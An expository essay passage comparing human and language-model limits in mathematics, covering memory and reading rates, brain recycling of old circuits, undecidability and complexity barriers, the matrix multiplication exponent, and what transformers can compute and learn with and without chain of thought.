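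Zheng and Meister's other observation, which matters more for mathematics, is that people can follow only one train of thought at a time, even though the eye and ear process thousands of things at once. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although a player who could examine them all together would have a huge advantage. They suggest that this limit goes back to the first brains, which steered animals toward food. An animal is in only one place and can move in only one direction at a time, so its brain never needed to follow several paths at once.

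Models write much faster than typists. At 100 tokens a second and four characters per token, a model would produce 400 bits per second, counting one bit per character as for typists. That is 40 times the typist's rate. By Leech and colleagues' rough estimate of its length, the chain of thought behind one of OpenAI's October results would take an expert typist between five days and three months to type without a break. A model still writes each chain one token at a time, but developers can run thousands of chains at once, which a person cannot do.

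### Storage and a lifetime of reading

The brain has more than enough storage capacity for mathematics. Zheng and Meister multiply about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, by 5 bits each and get roughly 50 terabytes. They consider this a vast overestimate of what anyone knows, because a person has to take in the information first. Someone who memorized 10 bits every second, day and night, for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes.

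Zheng and Meister respond to the objection that people absorb far more than this without noticing. They give the example of kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted, but they had learned only that edges lie within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180, which amounts to about two bits. This answer is convincing for simple statistics of that kind, but less so for something like learning to recognize thousands of faces.

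People also forget. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from rates of learning and forgetting that an adult remembers about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. If he was roughly right, how fast people learn and forget limits what they know long before the brain runs out of space.

A model stores what it has learned in its parameters. The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3, along with its training data, in November 2025. The 32-billion-parameter version takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Like the count of synapses, this figure is an upper limit on what the model can store and does not measure what it has learned. It is easier to compare how much information humans and models take in.

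Suppose someone reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, every day for 60 years:

250 × 60 × 8 × 365 × 60 ≈ 2.6 billion words

The Allen Institute pretrained Olmo 3 on about 6 trillion tokens. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so that is around 4.5 trillion words, or more than 1,700 such lifetimes.

This is an enormous advantage in breadth, since no person can read even a thousandth of the model's training text. But it also suggests that the model has poor sample efficiency, because nobody needs to read 2.6 billion words to become a mathematician. A student who read ten pages of mathematics a day, at 400 words a page, would read fewer than 15 million words in ten years, which would be enough to bring some students to the research frontier.

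The comparison is not quite fair to the model, because most of its 4.5 trillion words have nothing to do with mathematics, and the student also learns from lectures, exercises, diagrams and a supervisor's corrections. Evolution gave the student a head start as well. Zheng and Meister estimate that the genome holds at most 0.8 gigabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain, so this head start is not a large store of knowledge. The genome could instead supply a good inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some explanations of the data over others. Even with these allowances, the gap is very large, and developers are looking for training methods that would narrow it.

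### Which neural patterns are quick to learn

Some things are hard to learn even when they involve very little information. Sadtler, Quick and colleagues found a possible reason in a study of two macaque monkeys, *Neural constraints on learning* (2014). The monkeys moved a cursor on a screen by changing activity in their motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Electrodes picked up 85 to 91 signals from neurons, and a computer translated them into the cursor's speed and direction.

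When one neuron becomes more active, certain others tend to become more or less active with it. At the start of each day the researchers recorded these correlations and found that about ten dimensions captured most of the shared activity. They call the space formed by these dimensions the intrinsic manifold. They then changed how the computer translated neural activity into cursor movement, in one of two ways. After one kind of change, the monkey could regain control with its usual patterns of activity by learning which pattern now moved the cursor where. After the other, it had to produce patterns that its neurons did not normally produce.

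The monkeys regained good control within hours when their usual neural patterns were enough. When they needed new patterns, they made little progress and did not get better at it during the study. The researchers checked that both sorts of change disrupted the cursor equally at first and required similar adjustments from individual neurons, so the difference probably came from the existing wiring. The Simons Foundation's *Neural ‘Recycling’ Key to Short-Term Learning* (2018) describes a later study by some of the same researchers, which also found that the brain reuses old patterns during short-term learning.

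Sadtler and colleagues speculate that thought works the same way, and that old patterns are enough to recombine familiar ideas but creating new ideas requires new patterns. This would fit the experience of physics students, who learn to apply Newton's laws to a new machine in an afternoon but need months to get used to quantum mechanics. However, nobody has shown that thought works this way. The experiment studied one brain area in two monkeys for a few hours at a time, and Sadtler and colleagues expected that several days of practice might help with the harder task.

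Artificial networks may have a similar limit. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* describes a simulated network in which learning within the existing patterns needed only small changes to the connections, while learning without that restriction needed larger and more variable ones. A language model is a very different network, but it too might learn a variation on what it knows more easily than material unlike anything in its training. Unlike teachers, its developers can start again with a new network.

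### Brain systems that evolved for other purposes

The brain's existing wiring may shape what mathematics people can learn. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene proposes that education "recycles" older brain systems, so that algebra uses circuits that evolved to handle quantity and space. The psychologist David Geary similarly distinguishes evolved abilities such as speech, which children pick up with little instruction, from abilities such as reading and algebra, which schools have to teach.

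Amalric and Dehaene (2016), in *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, scanned the brains of 15 professional mathematicians and 15 other academics. Participants heard a series of statements, thought about each for four seconds, and judged it true, false or meaningless. Some statements were mathematical, such as "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant," and the rest concerned history and nature. The mathematicians judged 63% of the mathematical statements and 65% of the others correctly, so the two sets were about equally hard for them. The other academics got 37% of the mathematical statements right, barely better than guessing.

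In the mathematicians, algebra, analysis, geometry and topology all activated much the same regions, which also respond to numbers and simple formulas in people with no mathematical training. Language areas were hardly involved. Easy mathematics activated these regions more than hard history did, so difficulty did not explain the difference between the two subjects. The mathematicians also showed a weaker response to faces in nearby areas, possibly because mathematics had taken over some of the space.

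This supports the recycling account, but it cannot show how the overlap came about. In Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?*, the neuroscientist Daniel Ansari points out that advanced training might change how people do arithmetic, or arithmetic might lay the foundation for advanced mathematics. Núñez (2017) questions the premise that people are born with a sense of pure number.

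More recently, Morfoisse, Becuwe and colleagues (2026), in *Initial organization and progressive expansion of the math-responsive brain network*, scanned 53 children aged five and six around the time they started school, and 35 of them again two years later. The children judged sentences such as "Three plus three is six." The network that adults use for mathematics already responded in the youngest children. Schooling mostly strengthened it, though it also expanded a little into neighboring areas. A full test of recycling would require knowing what those areas did before, which researchers do not yet know.

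Even if Dehaene is right about where mathematics happens in the brain, this might not explain why it is hard. *Math and the Caveman Imagination*, by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, made this objection in 2015 after the physicist Brian Greene said that brains evolved to survive in the wilderness, where nobody needed imaginary numbers to escape a lion. Davis replies that reading stories, singing, telling jokes and talking nonsense were just as useless against lions, but people find them easy and pleasant. Three-dimensional geometry would probably have been useful, but people find it hard. Most people would also rather read four volumes about magic rings than a few dozen pages about parabolas, even though our ancestors saw a parabola every time they threw a stone and never saw a magic ring.

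Recycling offers a partial answer. On this account, a task is easy if it fits the circuits people already have, whether or not the task itself was ever useful. Novels fit because they are about people who want things and deceive one another, which human brains deal with all day. The children in the French study were faster and more accurate with sentences about social life, such as one about a policeman's opinion of thieves, than with sentences about mathematics. But recycling does not explain why geometry is hard, since geometry should fit circuits for space very well. The explanation is also circular if our only evidence that a task fits the brain badly is that people find it hard.

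Davis thinks no explanation will be much good until we know how minds carry out these tasks, and later evidence from computers gives his view some unexpected support. In 2015 he said that basic mathematics was much easier for computers than understanding stories, but language models wrote fluent stories before they could multiply reliably. How hard a task is depends on how the learner does it, and a language model does mathematics very differently from a mathematician. It learns mathematics mainly through text, while the mathematicians in the scanner hardly used their language areas. In a sense it recycles too, because it uses the same parameters for algebra and grammar.

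### How people get round the limits

Human mathematics has gone much further than one would expect from limits of four chunks and 10 bits per second. Part of the reason is notation, which helps a whole field in the way Smith's digits helped his memory. James Clerk Maxwell's 1865 theory of electricity and magnetism had 20 equations. Oliver Heaviside and others later rewrote its core as four, using symbols that treat the three components of a field as one object. The physics stayed the same, but a student could now keep the whole theory in mind. In this way, a tight memory limit can also push people to invent better concepts.

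Writing helps as well. The multiplication is easy once 1,410 and 282 are on paper, and people can write a 100-page proof because they never have to hold more than a few lines in mind. A model's chain of thought serves the same purpose.

These methods are limited by the time it takes to learn each chunk. Smith needed long practice to make three binary digits feel like one, and a physicist needs years before Maxwell's four equations feel like four things. Future researchers spend most of their school and university years building such chunks. As knowledge grows, there is more to learn, which the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. His 2009 study of American inventors found that age at first invention, specialization and team size had all increased over time. The growth of mathematics should affect mathematicians in much the same way.

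People working in large teams can learn more than any of them could alone. About 100 mathematicians classified the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, in several hundred papers written over decades. The 2015 paper reporting a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass had more than 5,000 authors. One person probably could not have done either in a lifetime. The limit on human learning in these fields therefore depends on how well people share what they know, as well as on individual brains.

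People share knowledge slowly. Zheng and Meister cite a study of 17 languages in which speech carried about 39 bits per second. At that rate, an hour's lecture conveys less than 18 kilobytes, and the listeners will forget much of it. A typical American home downloads data at 262 million bits per second (The New York Times, 2024), fast enough to download the 64 gigabytes of Olmo 3 in a little over half an hour. A community of models therefore does not have to bear Jones's burden again with each new member, although identical copies have identical gaps in knowledge.

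## Limits that hold for every learner

A machine without the limits of a brain could still run into limits in mathematics itself. Mathematicians have proved that some kinds of problem cannot be solved by any general method, and that others can be solved only by methods that can take longer than the age of the universe. If human mathematicians were already close to these barriers, the shared-limits view would be right, and better hardware or training would not help machines much.

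### Questions that no single method can settle

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. Suppose there were such a program, called H. We could then write a program, D, that takes the code of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own code. D then runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". If we give D its own code, H's output about D is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

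This matters because many mathematical questions can be restated as whether some program stops. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first exception. Anyone who had H could settle the conjecture by using it to check whether this program stops.

Kurt Gödel had found a related limit in 1931. He proved that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms for arithmetic, some true statements about whole numbers cannot be proved from those axioms. Gödel constructed his example specifically to be unprovable. In 1977 Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found a more natural one, a statement about coloring sets of numbers that cannot be proved in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Mathematicians know the statement is true because they have proved it from slightly stronger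 axioms.

The statements that Gödel's theorem shows to be unprovable depend on the axioms, and a machine can use stronger axioms as easily as a person can. Turing's theorem rules out any single method that answers every question of a certain kind, but a learner might still answer every question that anyone cares about, using a different method for each.

### Proofs too long to write down

Some theorems have only enormous proofs, and Gödel showed in 1936 how to construct such theorems. An example is "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols", where a googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If the statement had a proof that short, it would be false, and Peano arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the statement is true. It can be proved in Peano arithmetic by checking that no string of fewer than a googolplex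 symbols is a proof of it, but this takes more than a googolplex symbols. The argument above takes only a few lines because it also assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

The logician Harvey Friedman found less artificial examples. One concerns trees, which are branching diagrams made of points and lines. In any long enough sequence of trees where the first has at most 11 points, the second at most 12, and so on, some tree fits inside a later one. Peano arithmetic is strong enough to prove this, but only with proofs whose length is A(1000) or more. The sequence A starts with A(0) = 1, and each later value is 2 raised to the power of the previous one. Its first values are 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the next has 19,729 digits. The theorem has a short proof in a stronger system that also allows reasoning about infinite sets of numbers.

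No amount of computing power would make the long proofs feasible, but one new axiom makes them short. A learner stuck on length therefore needs better axioms or concepts more than it needs speed. For proofs of moderate length, the barrier depends on the reader. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read the 17 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof, which computers checked in about a day.

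### Problems that are solvable but expensive

Presburger arithmetic is the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. A program can decide whether any statement in it is true, such as "every number equals x + x or x + x + 1 for some x". However, Fischer and Rabin (1974) proved in *Super-exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic* that for any such program and every large enough n, some statement n symbols long takes more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps, where c is a fixed positive number. Good mathematical intuition would not help, because the shortest proofs are also that long, and so even a program that always guesses right would need that many steps.

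For example, if c were 0.1 and the bound already applied to short statements, the worst statement with 50 symbols would take about 4 billion steps, which a computer can do in seconds. Doubling the length to 100 symbols would raise the worst case to about 10³⁰⁸ steps.

But these are the hardest statements, and most that people want to decide are much easier. The "omega" routine that finished the Lean proof about odd numbers decides simple statements of this kind almost instantly. Fürer (1982), in *The complexity of presburger arithmetic with bounded quantifier alternation depth*, showed that limiting how often a statement switches between "for every" and "there is" removes one of the two exponentials.

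Researchers believe that many other problems take a lot of computation to solve, but they have not proved it. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer only has to look up 44,850 pairs to check a proposed group. But nobody knows a method for finding one that is much faster than trying all the groups, and there are far too many to try.

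Problems whose solutions are quick to check belong to a class called NP, and those that are also quick to solve belong to P. "Quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its cube. The friends problem is NP-complete, so a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Finding a reasonably short formal proof is one of these problems, because Lean can check a proof quickly. If P equaled NP, an algorithm could efficiently find a proof of any theorem that has such a proof, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). If P and NP differ, as most researchers believe, no algorithm can do this in every case.

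Whether P and NP differ has been an open question since 1971. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) reports that researchers have proved three broad families of techniques cannot answer it. Fortnow doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, whether from a person or a machine.

Beliefs about which problems are hard can also turn out to be wrong. 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables makes a logical formula true. Since 1999 many researchers had assumed that the worst cases take at least 2^(cn) steps, for some positive c. OpenAI proved this false in October 2026 (Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026). The exponent in the new algorithm grows slightly more slowly than n. The best algorithm for the traveling salesman problem, which is also NP-complete,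 still takes about 2ⁿ steps for n cities. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson nevertheless lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. He raised it to 96% in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture (*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). Narayanan's claim that NP-complete problems are hard for people and machines alike relies on P ≠ NP, which is probably true but still unproved.

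Even if P and NP differ, machines can still do mathematics, because AI systems already find proofs of theorems that people had failed to prove. Fortnow says that in 2022 he did not imagine they would do this within five years. Programs also solve many practical 3-SAT problems easily, because those are rarely the worst cases.

### Multiplying matrices

Matrix multiplication is a rare case where we now know both the best result people had achieved and the best possible result. A matrix is a table of numbers. The schoolbook method uses eight multiplications to multiply a pair of two-by-two matrices. In 1969, Volker Strassen found that seven are enough.

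The saving grows with size, because the four entries can themselves be matrices. Each time the number of rows doubles, the schoolbook method needs eight times as many multiplications, but Strassen's needs only seven times as many. For n rows the schoolbook method therefore takes n³ multiplications and Strassen's about n^2.81, since 2^2.81 is about 7. Researchers call the lowest power that any method can approach the exponent of matrix multiplication. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) lists the records up to August 2026, and OpenAI broke the last of them in October:

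| Date | Found by | Exponent at most |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | Schoolbook method | 3 |
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.807 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.376 |
| 2024 | Alman and colleagues | 2.371339 |
| August 2026 | Google DeepMind's AI-based optimizer | 2.371177 |
| October 2026 | OpenAI's AI | 2.25 |

The exponent of matrix multiplication cannot be below 2, because a method must compute all n² entries of the answer. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. The proof shows that any method consisting of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that minimum is 500 million, while the schoolbook method uses a trillion.

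Maier (2026) outlines the argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If a matrix multiplication algorithm had an exponent below 9/4, someone could use it repeatedly to shrink a certain kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Eventually the network would be smaller than a minimum that OpenAI proved separately, which is a contradiction.

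No learner, however intelligent, can find a method of this kind with a lower exponent. But a computer can also work on the individual binary digits of numbers, instead of only adding and multiplying the numbers as indivisible objects, and nobody has proved the same bound for methods that do this. The mathematician and computer scientist Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), thinks the bound probably holds for them too.

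The theorem also concerns exact answers for arbitrary matrices. Faster methods may be possible when an approximate answer is enough or when the matrices are mostly zeros. The exponent describes how the number of steps grows with matrix size, so it does not determine which method is fastest at the sizes people use. Maier expects no change in practical computing.

### How close people are to these limits

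In 2024 the human record for the matrix multiplication exponent was 2.371, and the limit is 2.25. For matrices with a million rows, the operation counts differ by a factor of about five, ignoring constant factors. People had come similarly close with the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method since the 1960s takes about N log N operations for N data points. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI proved that about N√(log N) operations of a standard type are enough, and that no method does much better. For a million data points, the two counts differ by a factor of four or five.

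People have practically reached the limit of efficiency in sorting. Any method that sorts a million items by comparing two at a time needs at least 18.49 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which John von Neumann invented in 1945, needs at most 18.95 million.

For these well-studied tasks, then, the limit for humans is close to the limit for any learner. But in these tasks people were looking for the most efficient procedure, and a superhuman mathematician would mostly do other things, such as finding proofs. People tried for more than fifty years to discover the exponent of matrix multiplication and prove it, without success, and AI did both. No known theorem limits such work to the level of the best human mathematicians.

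A better argument for the shared-limits view works even if the limit is not exactly at the human level. If solving a problem with n variables takes 2ⁿ steps, a machine a billion times faster than another can handle only about 30 more variables in the same time, because 2³⁰ is about a billion. All learners, weak and strong, would then get stuck at about the same problem size. But if the number of steps needed to multiply n × n matrices grows as n^2.25, the same speed advantage lets the machine multiply matrices with 10,000 times as many rows.

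If people and machines could find proofs only by trying every possible one, finding proofs would be like the first case, and even an enormous advantage in computing would not take machines much further than people. But mathematicians and language models do not search blindly, and the example of the trees shows that the right new assumption can reduce an impossibly long proof to a short one. How far a learner gets therefore depends a great deal on its ideas, and these theorems do not limit how good those ideas can be.

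### The Lucas–Penrose argument

Some thinkers have argued that Gödel's limit holds for machines but not for people. The philosopher John Lucas proposed this in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in books from 1989 onward. If they are right, the human mind can do mathematics that no program can. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of Penrose's version, which goes roughly as follows:

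1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning.
2. The mathematician knows that this reasoning is sound, meaning that it never leads to anything false. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the statement that F captures the mathematician's reasoning.
3. The mathematician can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. This is a statement that F′ cannot prove if it is consistent.
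4. But everything the mathematician can see on this supposition should be provable in F′. This is a contradiction, so no such F exists.

The usual reply to the second step is that Gödel's theorem shows only that if a system is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true, and a machine can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the mathematician has to know that a complete description of their own reasoning contains no contradiction. People are not reliable judges of this. Gottlob Frege tried to base arithmetic on axioms that seemed sound to him, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* lists consistency first among the objections. Krajewski, in *Did Gödel prove that we are not machines*, objects that Lucas's reasoning begs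 the question.

Gödel himself was more careful, concluding only that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that the mind can never solve. As the philosopher Koellner points out, he did not argue that his theorems show that the mind cannot be a machine.

The argument also fits language models poorly. A model can make mistakes, correct them and adopt stronger axioms, much as a person can, so it does not have to work from one fixed set of axioms. Nobody has found a theorem that people can prove but that Gödel's limit prevents machines from proving.

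### Whether new results get harder to find

It is more plausible that nothing stops a stronger learner completely, but that each new result costs more than the last. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found evidence of this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They measured research productivity by dividing the rate of progress by the amount of research:

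research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that the number of transistors on a computer chip had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but that keeping up this pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers. Research productivity therefore fell by the same factor. The paper also found declines in research productivity in farming, medicine and the American economy as a whole.

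A rise of this kind in the work required could slow machines down without stopping them. Suppose that the work needed for each doubling grows 18-fold every 20 doublings, ignoring the physical limits of chips. A workforce that suddenly became 1,000 times larger would make rapid progress at first. Its pace would return to the old one after about 48 doublings, or 2.4 periods of 20, because each doubling would then take about 1,000 times as much work (18^2.4 ≈ 1,000).

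It is unclear how far the decline in research productivity extends to mathematics, where there is no agreed way to measure progress. Whether the decline also affects machines depends on its cause. If researchers find the easiest ideas first, machines will face the same increasing difficulty. Machines can mostly avoid it if the main cause is what Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge, the growing amount researchers must learn before they can contribute something new.

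Between 1990 and 2024, people lowered the record exponent for matrix multiplication only from 2.376 to 2.371. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI lowered it by 0.12, more than 20 times as much. The earlier slowdown seems to have come largely from the methods people were refining rather than from ideas running out, since there was still a much better method to find.

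## How a model's architecture affects what it can learn

The theorems of complexity theory hold for every learner, and they allow for abilities well beyond those of the best people. A language model's architecture could still keep it from reaching that level. Almost all leading models are transformers, an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017. If no transformer can do a certain kind of reasoning, more data and computing power will not change that.

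### What a transformer can do in one pass

A transformer is a stack of layers, 32 in some small models and 80 in Llama 3.1 70B. It turns each token into a list of numbers, and every layer updates all the lists. In each layer, attention first mixes information from earlier tokens into each list, giving the most weight to the relevant ones. A small network then processes each list separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to predict the next token. The whole calculation is called a pass.

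All the work within one layer happens in parallel, so a result from layer 3 is available only from layer 4 onward. In a model with 32 layers, information therefore goes through at most 32 rounds of processing. A longer input increases the work in each layer but not the number of layers.

A shuffling game with five cups in a row shows why this matters. The player gets a list of moves that rearrange the cups and must name the final order. If each move amounts to an even number of swaps, the cups can end up in 60 different orders. (Mathematicians call this set of rearrangements A₅.) Following 1,024 moves one by one takes 1,024 steps. But two moves in a row amount to one rearrangement, so we can combine the moves in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes only ten rounds.

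Complexity theorists classify problems by what it takes to solve them. Three classes matter here, each containing the one before:

- TC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve, however long the input. Each gate can read any number of inputs and test whether most of them are 1, so the circuit can count. Adding, multiplying and sorting whole numbers are in TC⁰.
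- L contains the problems that a program can solve with very little memory, about enough to keep its place in the input. The cup game is one.
- P, familiar from the question of whether P equals NP, contains the problems that are quick to solve.

A transformer that answers in a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026). This assumes that the number of layers is fixed and the model's numbers have roughly as many digits as are needed to write a position in the text. Most researchers believe that the cup game is not in TC⁰, which would mean that no fixed transformer can play games of every length in one pass. But nobody has proved even that TC⁰ is smaller than P, so this limit on the cup game rests on a conjecture.

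A transformer needs only a moderate number of layers to follow sequences of moves of practical length. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for n moves, because a transformer can combine moves in pairs (⌈ ⌉ means rounding up). That is 29 layers for 64 moves and 77 for 262,144. When they trained networks on the game, each doubling of the number of moves took about 4.8 more layers. Extra width helped less than extra layers, since doubling the width of a six-layer network added only about seven moves. In similar experiments by He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, networks with two, four and eight layers could follow about 8, 30 and 110 moves.

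### What written steps add

A chain of thought lets a model feed a result from its last layer back into its first, as part of the text for the next pass. In the cup game, the model can write down the current order after every move. The next pass then only has to apply one more move to that order, so the game can continue until the context window is full.

How much this helps depends on the length of the chain of thought, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out:

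| Steps written for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n (20 for a million tokens) | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | The cup game too, and every task that involves keeping track of a fixed number of states |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

The second row includes a later improvement on the 2023 paper, which had shown only that such problems are in L. The last two rows assume a slight change to how each layer rescales its numbers and an idealized form of attention that divides its weight equally among the best-matching tokens and ignores the rest. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that a model with ordinary attention and a chain of unlimited length can carry out any computation that a computer can. Real context windows are finite, and a chain of n³ steps would take far too much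 computation for most inputs.

He and colleagues tested whether models use what they write. They trained small networks to write the order of the cups after every move, and these networks were always right, even with 128 moves. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler just before the answer, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (one in 60, or 1.7%). Networks that wrote down only some of the orders, such as every second one, also did no better than guessing.

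The same experiment on real mathematics gave similar results. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for high school students, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B scored 82 percentage points lower when filler replaced its chain of thought. Shuffling the sentences of the chain made almost no difference, since one of them still contained the answer. Nobody knows how many of these problems a transformer could solve in one pass, so the score may have dropped partly because the model was trained to rely on its chain of thought.

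### Learning a hidden rule from answers alone

Even if a transformer could solve a problem with the right parameters, training still has to find them. Researchers often study this with a puzzle about parity (whether a number is odd or even). Someone secretly chooses a subset of 30 positions. Each example consists of 30 random bits and a label, which is 1 if the secret positions contain an odd number of ones and 0 if they contain an even number. There are 2³⁰ possible subsets, about a billion.

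Linear algebra finds the right one from a few dozen examples. Let s₁ be 1 if the first position is in the subset and 0 if it is not, and so on. Each example then gives an equation, in which we care only about odd and even, so 1 + 1 = 0. With three positions, three examples might be:

- 110 has label 1, so s₁ + s₂ = 1
- 011 has label 1, so s₂ + s₃ = 1
- 111 has label 0, so s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Adding the first and third equations gives s₃ = 1. Then s₂ must be 0 and s₁ must be 1, so the secret positions are the first and the third. With 30 positions, 40 random examples leave only one possible subset more than 99.9% of the time.

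Developers instead train neural networks using gradients, which show how a small change to each parameter would affect the error. This works well when a nearly right rule makes fewer mistakes than a completely wrong one, but in the parity puzzle it makes just as many. Suppose the secret positions are 1 and 3, and the network uses 1, 2 and 3. Its answer is right whenever the second bit is 0, which is half the time. Every other wrong subset is also right exactly half the time, so the error doesn't show how close the network is to the right one.

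Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, use a formula for how little the gradient reveals. Averaged over all inputs, its variance from one secret subset to another is at most

F² / N

where F measures how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters, and N is the number of possible subsets. If the secret has 15 of 30 positions, N is about 155 million, and the gradients typically differ by less than F/12,000. With 32 of 64 positions, they differ by less than a billionth of F. In a sample of 100,000 examples, chance correlations are far larger than that.

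Kim and Suzuki proved that, under certain conditions, a network will do no better than guessing after any reasonable number of training steps. The secret subset must grow in proportion to the input, the network's own gradients must not be enormous, and each gradient must contain a tiny error, which may be the worst possible. The network must also process each example separately, which rules out adding equations together as linear algebra does. The result is strongest for exponentially large samples.

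Intermediate steps make the puzzle easy. To find the parity of 32 secret bits, we can combine them in pairs, then combine the 16 results in pairs, and so on. If the training data include the correct result of every step, the network has to find only two relevant values at a time. Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can then learn the rule in a single training update, from a number of examples slightly larger than the square of the input length. They made the learning task easier by fixing part of the network in advance so that it could combine two bits correctly.

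The researchers also trained networks on 64-bit inputs with 32 secret positions. A network that received feedback only on its final answer never did better than guessing, even though it could produce 31 intermediate values. Feedback on every step was not quite enough either, because early mistakes spoiled the later steps. Training succeeded when they supplied the correct earlier steps, or when they added a check that held back later steps until the earlier ones were working.

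Written steps also greatly reduce the number of examples a network needs. In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to learn rules that depend on a secret set of positions in a 100-bit input. Without steps, ten million examples were not enough once there were four secret positions, but with steps the networks learned rules with 20 to 100. They also proved that without steps, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of secret positions if the network sees each example only a fixed number of times and has too little memory to store many of them. Repeating the examples more often can overcome this limit. With six secret positions out of 20, most networks learned the rule without steps after going through the same 10,000 examples up to 1,000 times, though with steps five times was enough.

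Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, extend the explanation to other tasks. They define a task's globality degree as the smallest number of input tokens that together give any useful clue to the answer, beyond what the count of each token gives. If the secret has 15 of 30 positions, the degree is 15, because any 14 bits reveal nothing about the answer. Another task is to decide from a jumbled list of connections whether two points lie on one large ring or on two separate rings of n points each. Its degree is at least n. A transformer with 10 million parameters could not learn this task for n = 7, even after 100,000 updates with 512 new examples each.

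Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer trained from scratch can efficiently learn to do better than guessing on a task only if the task's globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They have proved this for a version of the ring task with three rings, assuming random starting parameters and gradients of limited precision. Letting the model write notes does not help if its training data has no examples of what to write. But when the training data included a walk around the ring from point to point, each step depended on only about three tokens, and the model learned the task.

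These results are about training rather than what a transformer can represent. Wen and colleagues proved that even a one-layer transformer has parameters that solve the parity puzzle. A model that has learned linear algebra from textbooks can also solve it after training, by writing out the equations or running a short program. Similarly, hardly anyone would spot the subset by looking at examples, but a student who knows linear algebra can work it out on paper. This partly supports the inheritance view, because the models get these steps from human writing. However, reinforcement learning on written reasoning may also produce steps that nobody wrote down.

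One variant of the puzzle, in which a fraction of the labels are randomly flipped, seems hard for everyone. The equations contradict one another, so ordinary linear algebra fails. Nobody knows an efficient method for long inputs, and cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the assumption that none exists.

### Number formats and longer inputs

Transformers have trouble with arithmetic, even though addition and multiplication are in TC⁰ and should therefore be easy for them. Part of the reason is how numbers enter the model. Many models divide text into tokens, which are pieces that occur often, regardless of what they mean. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) gives an example in which 12345 might be a single token while 12346 is split into 123 and 46. The same digit in the same place is then represented completely differently from one number to the next. This probably also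 explains why models used to output that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The tokens after the decimal point were 11 and 9, and 11 is greater than 9. Meta avoided some of these problems in Llama 3 by dividing numbers into groups of up to three digits.

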